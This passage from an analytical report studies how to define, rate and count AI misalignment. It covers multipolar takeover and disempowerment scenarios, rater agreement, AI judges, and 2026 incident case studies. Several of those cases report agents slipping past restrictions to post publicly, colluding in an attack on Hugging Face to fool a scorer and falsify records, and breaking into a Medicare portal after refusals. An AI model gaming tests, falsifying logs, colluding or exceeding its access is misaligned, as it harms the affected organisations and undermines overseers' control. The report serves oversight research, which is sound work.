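| Settles on high prices with a rival's agent | Perhaps, since profits rise | Customers and the competition authority |
| Moves part of the profits to an account that only it controls | No | The owner |

All four acts gain power, but only the last is clearly misaligned power-seeking. Whether the others are misaligned depends on the agent's instructions. If the owner told it to get ahead by any legal means, hiring the vans is wanted behaviour to the owner, however much it hurts everyone else.

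Hammond and colleagues give a milder example, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later where to eat. The user is delighted, but the restaurants lose money on the empty tables. An evaluator applying the developer's rules might approve this behaviour, but a regulator should not, especially if thousands of people used the same assistant.

Competition also affects whether power is worth seeking. A short post, *Alignment, conflict, powerseeking*, observes that having power helps with most goals, but trying to get it provokes conflict, which can destroy what both sides wanted. Whether seeking power is worthwhile depends on who holds it now, how far the parties agree about what to do with it, and how much they would lose in a fight. Real competitors have something to fight over, unlike those in Turner's divided universe, who could not reach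 one another's resources. But a system that is fairly content with how its rivals use their resources has less reason to start a fight than one that expects to get nothing.

The post adds that observers can also reason from a system's behavior back to its causes. A system that willingly escalates a dispute probably either disagrees strongly with those in power or expects to lose little by fighting. A peaceful system is harder to interpret, because a deceptive one would hide its disagreement until it was strong enough to win.

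### Whether AIs would hold one another back

If power is spread widely, the AI systems that would lose from a takeover have a reason to resist it. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay uses this to argue that takeover is less likely than many people fear. Wars are wasteful and risky, and an AI system could instead sell its services lawfully and buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips" with the proceeds. The commenter also thinks future wars are more likely to be fought between mixed groups of people and AI systems than between all AI systems and all humans.

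This is a good objection to the assumption that any AI system with an unusual goal would attempt a takeover, and it agrees with the ten-AI example, where dividing the winnings made rebellion unattractive. It is a less convincing reason to feel safe. Another commenter replies that an AI system could do terrible damage without breaking a law, for example by persuading politicians to permit factories whose waste heat eventually boils the oceans. Though extreme, the example shows that gaining power peacefully and lawfully can also be disastrous.

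Carlsmith raises a different problem with relying on AI systems to restrain each other. People would keep their power only as long as enough of those systems kept cooperating with them. The systems might rebel together, or each might separately stop taking instructions. Separate rebellions would usually have to happen close together to succeed, since a long gap would give people time to stop one before the next began. But a war or natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once, and a visible rebellion by some could lead others to join.

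The ten-AI example shows why others might follow. Obedience was worth 0.3 only because people stayed in charge. Suppose six systems have already joined the rebellion and will certainly win, and the winners give nothing to those who stayed out. Obedience is now worth 0, while joining as the seventh member is worth 1/7, or about 0.14. So a system that would never have started the rebellion now does better by joining it.

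Even if the AI systems hold each other back, they might do so by fighting. The first commenter accepts that a clash between mixed groups could be "a really bad war" and objects only to calling it an AI takeover. A 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe provides some evidence of this danger. Language models played the governments of eight countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

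More recent results are partly reassuring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on expert-written scenarios and found that they nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons. They threatened nuclear use far more often, however, and the models that escalated most were also among the least consistent from one run to the next. A general who relied on such a model couldn't be confident of what it would advise or how the other side would respond, since a threat that deters one opponent may provoke another. Because these are written exercises, they can't show how often governments would follow a model's advice.

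A war between evenly matched AI systems could kill millions of people and leave none of the systems in charge. Such a war would far exceed OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, but a definition that requires one system to seize control would exclude it. In a multipolar setting, a definition of catastrophe therefore needs a threshold based on the harm done, whether or not any AI system wins.

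## Counting harm that no single system set out to cause

Some researchers worry about harm that builds up gradually, with no clear beginning, while every AI system does roughly what its owner asks. If failure is defined one system at a time, none of these systems would count as having failed, however bad the total harm became. In a war between AI systems, by contrast, investigators could at least ask which system attacked first.

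Suppose 1,000 firms in one region each use an AI agent to run a factory, and each owner tells the agent to cut costs within the law. Every agent starts pumping groundwater because it is cheaper than buying water. As the water drains away, the ground slowly sinks and the firms' buildings crack. Each firm's pumping causes $5 million of damage, so the total is $5 billion. No agent has disobeyed, hidden anything or sought power. Each agent's share of the damage is also far below a $1 billion threshold like California's, which covers only harm from a "single incident".

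*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of AI risks to whole societies, describes how share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted in the 2010 "flash crash" and wiped more than $1 trillion off the U.S. stock market within minutes. The crash is good evidence that huge losses can happen without a culprit, but not that such losses last, because people later reversed the damage.

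### When the target replaces the purpose

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a slow decline he calls "going out with a whimper". The decline begins with a difference between goals people can measure quickly and goals they can't. An AI system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way to help him decide whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants.

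People therefore give AI systems measurable goals in place of what people really want, such as profit instead of value to customers, or fewer complaints instead of better policing. As the systems get better at improving these numbers, the numbers become worse guides to what people want. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own more and more on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect.

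For a while, people notice these problems and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so AI systems take over that job too, again by pursuing something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Most people do get richer for a time, so informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something is.

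In this account, people lose their ability to steer society. Christiano presents this as a result of failing to solve intent alignment, so he would place the failure in the individual systems. An evaluator who compares each system only with its written target could still miss the failure. Suppose a police force asks an agent to reduce the number of reported burglaries, and the agent makes the reporting form so long that victims give up. The agent has met its target without reducing burglary. A definition applied to each system separately can catch this only if it refers to what the police wanted as well as what they wrote down.

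This kind of harm is also hard to separate from power-seeking. The other half of Christiano's essay describes a sudden breakdown caused by systems that try to expand their own influence. He sees no clear boundary between a system whose target no longer matches what people want and one that isn't really pursuing the target at all.

### Competition with nobody in charge

Andrew Critch emphasizes competition more in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story begins with software that helps managers make decisions and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until together they can keep producing without outside help. Critch calls this network the "production web".

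Goods become very cheap, and workers retire with generous payments, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

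Critch retells the story with different details, such as software replacing engineers before managers or banks automating to keep up, but the ending is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Anyone can lead the way, and a walker who gets distracted soon catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person from going. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one AI company might not prevent a disaster, because a competitor would take its place.

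Critch thinks we can correctly blame this kind of harm on either the combined behaviour of many agents or the competitive pressure on them. If we blame the agents, the obvious remedy is to give each one a strong preference against pushing people aside; if we blame the pressure, it is to reduce competition and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He expects both remedies will probably be necessary.

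A definition of failure has to specify when the production web becomes one. The most useful threshold is the point at which people can no longer shut it down without intolerable harm, which also fits the 2026 definition of loss of control. In Critch and Russell's version, even a successful shutdown brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Waiting until people die would be too late, but an economy that can run without human workers isn't yet a disaster if people can still redirect it.

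### Asking who is accountable

Critch and Russell place the production web in a classification based on who created a harmful technology and what its creators expected it to do. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who list possible failures by asking a series of questions that together cover every case.

| Kind of harm | Who created the AI, and what they expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
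| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none mainly accountable | The production web |
| Bigger than expected | One group, which expected no major effect on society | A popular chatbot advises stressed users to take a step back, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs |
| Worse than expected | One group, which expected to do good | An email assistant learns to make users afraid of offending each other |
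| Wilful indifference | One group, which accepted harm as a side effect | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals, who intended harm | Terrorism |
| State weaponisation | A government, which intended harm | War |

Most definitions of misalignment compare what a system did with what its creators wanted. Critch and Russell point out that when many systems with different objectives interact, there may be no well-defined intention to compare the result with. This makes diffusion of responsibility the hardest case for those definitions to cover.

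In one of their smaller stories, a free algorithm predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, and some of those rejected can't find work and begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the arrest reports feed back into its predictions. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and the police suspect and arrest more of the unemployed. Yet the employers and the police got the predictions they asked for. A test of the algorithm's accuracy might not reveal the harm, because the predictions could become more accurate as the harm grew. To find it, an evaluator would have to track how people used the predictions.

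Critch and Russell accept that a classification can cover every case and still be useless. For example, sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case. Their classification is useful for finding out whom to regulate, but it doesn't measure how bad a harm is.

A single event can also have more than one kind of cause. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to destroy the other if attacked. A faulty detection system then sets off a war. The fault was an accident, but it killed everyone only because the countries had chosen to deter each other with these threats. An incident database that allowed only one cause per event would have to omit either the fault or the choice.

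### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary to them.

In the U.S., pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose wages, and with them much of their say over what the economy produces. Governments would also depend less on their citizens. A government that taxes its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and it relies on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies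 and equipped with automated police could ignore its citizens more safely.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear with those communities. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation even if no one who held them survived.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why using one institution to repair another might not work. If the state paid everybody an income from AI profits, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

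Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. A threshold based on deaths or property damage would count only the severe outcome. Kulveit's team regards even the milder one as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses. Readers who care mainly about comfort might disagree, so anyone who includes relative disempowerment in a definition should state that they value influence in itself.

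The paper uses "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, so an economy can count as misaligned when it drifts away from human interests, even if each AI system in it follows its instructions. A researcher who reserves "misalignment" for AI systems could accept that this drift can happen, but would need another word for it, such as "disempowerment".

### Whether honest AIs would prevent it

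In the discussion that followed Critch's post, Christiano objected that an AI system that was really trying to help its owner would presumably give a warning. He asked why an automated chief executive that was aligned with its shareholders wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. He also asked why aligned systems wouldn't work to secure food and oxygen if these were running out. He thought the story made sense only if the systems weren't aligned with their owners.

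Critch replied that the board would already have told the system to stop checking in so often, because the meetings made the company slower than its rivals. The system might warn that it would then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

The groundwater example shows what a warning can achieve. Suppose pumping saves each firm $1 million, and the damage from each firm's pumping falls equally on all 1,000 firms.

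- If everyone pumps, each firm saves $1 million and suffers $5 million of damage, so it ends up $4 million worse off than if nobody pumped.
- If one firm stops alone, it gives up $1 million and avoids only $5,000 of damage, which is its own share of the $5 million that its pumping causes.

An honest agent would therefore tell its owner that the region is heading for disaster and that stopping alone would cost the firm $995,000. The owner could take both facts into account and still keep pumping. This supports Critch's claim that good advice to each owner isn't enough.

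But the same numbers partly support Christiano. If more than 200 firms stop together, each avoids more than $1 million of damage, so the agreement benefits its members even if everyone else keeps pumping. Honest agents could find and propose this bargain, but it would be hard to keep, because each member would gain $995,000 by quietly pumping again. The firms would need a way to check on each other and punish cheating, or a government to do it for them.

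Another participant in the discussion thought governments would step in. A few large powers control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that unrestrained competition was going to kill them too. This argument is more convincing for a visible threat to leaders' lives than for a gradual loss of influence, which they might not see as a threat to themselves.

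The dispute is partly about words. Christiano said that a central example of misalignment is a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they really want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, whereas 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a fair warning about tiny faults that compound, but it doesn't apply if people can find and correct the faults along the way, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting.

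They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was too small for competition to matter much. He imagined an investor who saves 95% of her income while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (Steady compounding gives a smaller fall, of about a third.) Critch replied that small advantages add up. If one country let its most ruthless companies grow, its rivals might have to copy them. Christiano asked why ruthless companies would win against owners who cared about people but invested just as much. Critch answered that such owners would often find it easiest to invest in the ruthless companies. This is plausible but needs evidence from real markets.

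In the same discussion, Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of race this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Kulveit and colleagues quote his later estimate, from 2024, of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control and die out as a result. These are personal judgements, and the size of the change shows how little data constrains them.

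Basing the definition on what the owners knew can avoid much of the argument. If the automated chief executive clearly explains the danger and the board chooses to continue, the system is aligned with the board in Christiano's sense, and the fault lies with the board or the competition it faces. If the system lets the board believe all is well, it is misaligned. A system that obeys orders not to report is harder to classify, because an evaluator would need to know whether the board understood what it was giving up.

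Kulveit and colleagues doubt that knowledge would be enough. They expect companies and countries that resist automation to fall behind those that don't, and they think rules that require giving up a lot of profit will tempt people to evade them. But they suggest building AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests, so they accept that well-aligned systems could be part of the solution.

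A newer criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is reasonable to question, because mass unemployment could shrink the market for AI products, or public anger could halt the building of data centres. Either might stop the process while people could still reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, since they expect AI-run businesses to buy from each other and automated police to make protest less effective. But both developments come fairly late, so the early stages look easier to interrupt.

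### Adding the damage together

The most direct remedy is to apply the threshold to the total harm from many systems. This keeps the familiar units of deaths and dollars and would count the groundwater damage as a catastrophe. But somebody has to decide which harms to add together. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 agents run on the same model, no other model runs more than ten of them, and the damage builds up evenly over ten years.

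| What the regulator adds up | Largest total | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one firm's agent | $5 million | No |
| Damage from all firms in one year | $500 million | No |
| Damage from all agents that run on one model | $3 billion | Yes |
| Damage from all firms over ten years | $5 billion | Yes |

A rule also needs to require a common cause. Otherwise, 1,000 unrelated factory accidents around the world would count as a catastrophe once their combined damage was large enough. The regulator should also compare the damage with what human managers would have caused. If they would have pumped enough water to cause $4.5 billion of damage, the agents added only $500 million.

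Regulators already control some harms that are too small to notice one at a time. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, where no single meal does detectable damage but years of meals do. They also argue that the right behaviour for an AI system depends on how many copies are running. Sending one person to Central Park for lunch is good advice, but it becomes bad advice when a million copies of a bot give it at the same time. Evaluators could test for this before release by asking what would happen if every customer's agent made the same choice.

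To add up harm across companies, though, a regulator would need information from all of them. Critch and Russell propose that firms report their use of computing power much as they already report their use of money, and that one or more institutions monitor how algorithms interact around the world. This would be expensive and intrusive. It also wouldn't settle who should pay for the damage, since each firm could truthfully say that the total would have been almost the same without its contribution.

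### Measuring human influence

Adding up damage would miss relative disempowerment, in which people can lose influence without becoming poorer or being physically hurt. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring influence directly, by tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI systems, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular culture that people create. For politics, they suggest looking at how complicated laws have become and how well voting still works.

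These figures could give an early warning, but it is hard to know what level should count as failure. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among the open questions. They also note that AI that helps people decide is hard to distinguish from AI that decides for them. Even a steep fall in labour's share of income wouldn't prove that people had lost control, since a retired person earns no wages but can still vote.

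Organisations could also improve the figures without giving anyone more influence. Suppose a rule requires human approval of every major decision, and a manager approves 960 in an eight-hour day, which gives her 30 seconds for each. The company reports that people make all of its decisions, although she can do little more than click "approve". This is the problem Christiano describes with easily measured goals.

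A more direct test would be whether people can still change course. Critch and Russell want an oversight body to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call "the algorithmic economy". A hospital or tax office could try a smaller version now by running for a day without its AI systems and recording which services stopped. The result wouldn't establish what would happen in a whole economy, but repeating the test each year would show whether dependence was growing.

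### Treating it as a separate risk

Researchers can also leave this harm out of their definition of AI failure and study it under another name. The Apollo Research team set gradual disempowerment aside because its effects were too uncertain, and Google DeepMind's approach has a separate category for structural risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives "gradual loss of control" its own pathway, which involves many agents and no single defining event. According to the paper, much of the risk management will happen after AI systems are in use, through decisions about how society adopts AI and how people who lose their jobs can meet their needs.

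Excluding harm that no single system set out to cause keeps the definition of misalignment precise. A definition that also covers the tax system does little to help an engineer find out why an agent lied, and economists probably know more than engineers about falling wages.

Even if this kind of failure has a separate name, researchers still have to decide when it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues don't require a trigger, because people could permanently lose their influence without any crisis. A researcher using the first description would wait for a critical event that might never happen.

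The greater danger is that nobody takes responsibility for the separate risk. In 2021, Critch worried that there was almost no overlap between the people doing technical work on extinction risks from AI and those doing technical work on group processes. A company could pass every test of its own model while its customers' agents jointly caused $5 billion of damage.

A laboratory testing one model can reasonably leave this harm out if it reports the exclusion. A regulator responsible for the public has to count it, and should add up damage that has a common cause even when no individual system is at fault. Loss of human influence needs a separate measure and threshold, because measuring the cracked concrete would not show whether people could still turn the pumps off.

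## Turning the definition into labels and testing it on real incidents

Companies have no agreed way to record what happened when an AI agent does something unwanted. OpenAI admitted, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider field has a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

### A form with six fields

A rating form can turn the five choices into questions that people answer one at a time. It needs separate fields for the amount of actual and potential harm, because some failures are harmless only by luck.

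| Field | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whose wishes the behaviour went against (developer, user or affected public), what the system seemed to be pursuing, and the evidence |
| Actual harm | Deaths, injuries, financial losses and exposed data so far, each in its own unit |
| Plausible worst harm | The worst result the same behaviour could have had, given the system's access, with a rough probability |
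| Recoverability | Whether people could stop the system, halt the damage and restore what was lost, and at what cost |
| Power gained | Any access, money, computing power or influence that nobody gave the system, and how long it kept it |
| Systems involved | The number of agents, different models and owners, and whether the agents communicated |

Raters should be able to answer "unknown" in every field. Without that option they will guess, especially about intent.

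The form shouldn't add the answers into one score. If raters scored harm and power from 0 to 5 and added the two numbers, an agent that destroys a hospital's records and gains no power could get a total of 5, and so could an agent that secretly takes over a data centre and hurts nobody. The hospital would need its backups, while the data centre would need someone to find and remove the agent, so the total wouldn't show which response is needed. Gruetzemacher also keeps severity separate from cause, applying his three severity classes both to accidental loss of control and to cases where a system intentionally works against people.

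METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to ask whether the agents deceived people, whether they colluded and whether they would have been willing to do something worse. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Raters should therefore complete the form once with the basic facts and correct it when they know more about the cause.

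### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards, which helps with near misses. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, property damage or a violation of rights. In an AI hazard, these factors could plausibly lead to an incident. An entry under actual harm usually indicates an incident, and an entry only under plausible worst harm indicates a hazard.

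OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of a hazard. A model whose programs had frozen issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out, so nothing happened, and OpenAI rated the case low severity. That rating is correct for actual harm, but the plausible worst harm depends on what else was running there, which could have been nothing important or a colleague's week of work.

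"Plausibly" is a weak requirement, since an imaginative rater can connect almost any fault to a disaster. A rater who enters a worst case should therefore list the further steps needed to reach it. If several of those steps are unlikely, the rater should give the worst case a low probability.

### Single actions and whole trajectories

Raters also have to decide how much behaviour to judge at once. Many safety controls check one action at a time, which works well for short tasks. OpenAI warns that on longer tasks, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. In one of its cases, a model working on a problem tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A rater could recognise this attempt more easily from the whole trajectory than from any single step.

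Judging single actions also produces more false alarms as tasks get longer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent. A harmless trajectory of 1,000 actions then has a 63% chance of containing at least one flagged action.

However, people seem to agree more about single actions, judging by the kappas of 0.84 and 0.306 in the opening section. Engineers can also use a label on one action to see where they could have intervened. It makes sense to fill in the form once for each trajectory and mark the first action that went against someone's wishes.

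If agents work together, even a trajectory is too small a unit. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, so an analyst could report 700 failures or one. The event needs its own form, linked to the agents' trajectories, and anyone who publishes a failure rate should state whether it counts trajectories or events.

To test a monitor that follows whole trajectories, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the company assessed its own system and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

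### Measuring agreement between raters

Before trusting the labels, evaluators should have at least two people complete the form for the same cases without consulting each other. For a yes-or-no question, they can then calculate kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters most when failures are rare. Suppose two raters read 1,000 trajectories, and each marks 10 as severe, but they choose only 5 of the same ones:

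| | Second rater: severe | Second rater: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: severe | 5 | 5 |
| First rater: not severe | 5 | 985 |

The two raters agreed on 990 of the 1,000 trajectories, or 99%. But two raters who each marked 1% at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.49. The 99% figure also doesn't show that the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 trajectories that at least one of them called severe.

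On a scale such as 0 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 0 and 5. A weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. Evaluators should calculate agreement separately for each field and rewrite the question for any field with low agreement before collecting more labels.

### How Petri scores a transcript

People can't read every transcript, so laboratories increasingly use AI judges. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for this. A researcher describes a scenario, and an AI "auditor" acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the tools. An AI judge then picks out quotations from the transcript, writes a summary and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation.

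Most of the dimensions are fairly specific, but one, "misaligned behavior", covers anything that might be concerning. Anthropic found it among the hardest to calibrate and expects reasonable people to disagree about it. Judges sometimes gave a high score because they had found something striking, even when the instructions explicitly excluded it. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" seemed to help, apparently because the judges could record such findings there. A form for human raters should have a comments box for the same reason.

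Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because, like the power-seeking rates discussed earlier, they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. They are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios.

When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlation is a weaker test than agreement, since a judge that always scored two points higher the second time would have a perfect correlation. As a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10, and GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did.

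Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used three judges from different developers and expanded the library from 111 scenarios to 181. It also made the scenarios more realistic, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Claude models then recognised tests less often, with a median drop of 47.3%. But the new scenarios also made the opportunity to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked it, so a low score can mean that a model did not notice the opportunity. With the third version, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

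Neither of the first two announcements gives a figure for how well the judge's scores match human ones, though Anthropic advises users to check the scores against transcripts they have read themselves. Researchers working on Petri's realism later compared the judge with human labels on one dimension, whether a model remarks that it is being tested, and then changed the judge to score one dimension at a time. Anyone who relies on the scores for deception or power-seeking should make the same comparison, because several AI judges can agree with each other and all be wrong.

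### Ten severe failures in a million

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 trajectories include 10 severe failures, and that a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failure | 9 | 1 |
| No severe failure | About 1,000 | About 998,990 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged trajectories are severe failures. An analyst who counted every flagged trajectory as a severe failure would put the rate at about 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

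The judge is still useful for deciding what people should read. At ten minutes each, one person could check all the flagged trajectories in about four working weeks, whereas reading all million would take more than 80 years. Adding a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about 8 real failures and 1 false alarm flagged by both. But judges built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

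Finding what the judge missed is harder. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged trajectories would have about a 1% chance of including the missed failure. Evaluators can instead insert staged failures and count how many the judge catches, but a precise estimate needs many of these. If the judge catches 9 out of 10, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Staged failures may also be easier to recognise than real ones.

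OpenAI faces this problem on a larger scale. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other incidents, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If its search tool wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs, it would raise a million false alarms for every billion harmless runs.

### An unapproved post on GitHub

OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a small failure that is hard to classify. The company was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's own instructions ask people to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions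 that should have stopped it.

The user's instruction was specific, and the restrictions also indicated that nobody wanted the model to post publicly. Posting anyway suggests that the model put completing the contest ahead of obeying the user, which would be misalignment. But OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks. If this one had lost track of the word "only", the cause was partly a lack of skill. Evaluators could rerun the task and repeat the instruction just before the model submits its result. If it still posts publicly, forgetting is a poor explanation.

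Nobody reported any injury or damage, but the result was irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, yet other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it, including one from Opus 4.7, another company's model. A definition based on irreversibility alone would class this as a serious failure, although the main consequence was faster progress in a contest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

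Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the agents were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

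OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a particular program by using a specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, which led to the attack.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible. An impossible task has no honest solution to steal, so they needed to make the scorer accept a false success.

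The August finding rests on better evidence. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' message board. But they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The same model had taken part in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They warn that their findings may be too charitable to the agents. A rater should therefore record the motive as probable and note that both accounts describe agents trying to cheat a test.

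The difference still matters for judging how serious the failure was, because copying an answer spoils one result, while learning to fool a scorer can spoil every result the scorer produces. At least 20% of the agents studied expressed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the intended target was the automated scorer rather than people. This is somewhat reassuring about intent, but people use those records too, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

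The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's cheating and because they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others, unlike the self-interested systems in the ten-AI example, which joined only for a share of the winnings. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other. The investigators didn't examine that possibility, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

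OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also reached other outside systems. It is hard to judge recoverability from how the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity to many agents' runs ending and to the lack of useful information about the scorer. Neither cause shows that people could have stopped the agents while they were still making progress.

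### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. After websites blocked its access to some of the data, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

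The agent was apparently trying to answer the question it had been given. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". By that standard the behaviour was unwanted, but the public statements contain little information about the agent's reasoning. The agent may have understood that it had no permission and continued anyway, or it may have treated the refusals as technical obstacles.

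Services Australia, which runs the portal, rated the event's impact as "low", and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). These statements are compatible on the form because the agency and Marles were describing actual harm, while Albanese was objecting to an agent ignoring a refusal and to OpenAI's delay in reporting it.

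The delay belongs under recoverability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the breach happened on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), and that OpenAI learned of it in August and notified the government on September 10. Services Australia took the portal offline five days later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's strategy chief agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. If the agent had kept its access and continued doing damage, nobody would have tried to stop it for almost two months.

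### Where the definitions disagree

The completed forms look like this:

| Field | GitHub | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Broke the user's instruction, probably to complete the contest | Broke the test's rules, probably to learn how to fool the scorer | Ignored refusals to answer a research question; reasoning unknown |
| Actual harm | None reported | Intrusion into the systems of at least two companies; total cost unknown | Exposure of non-public statistics and file names |
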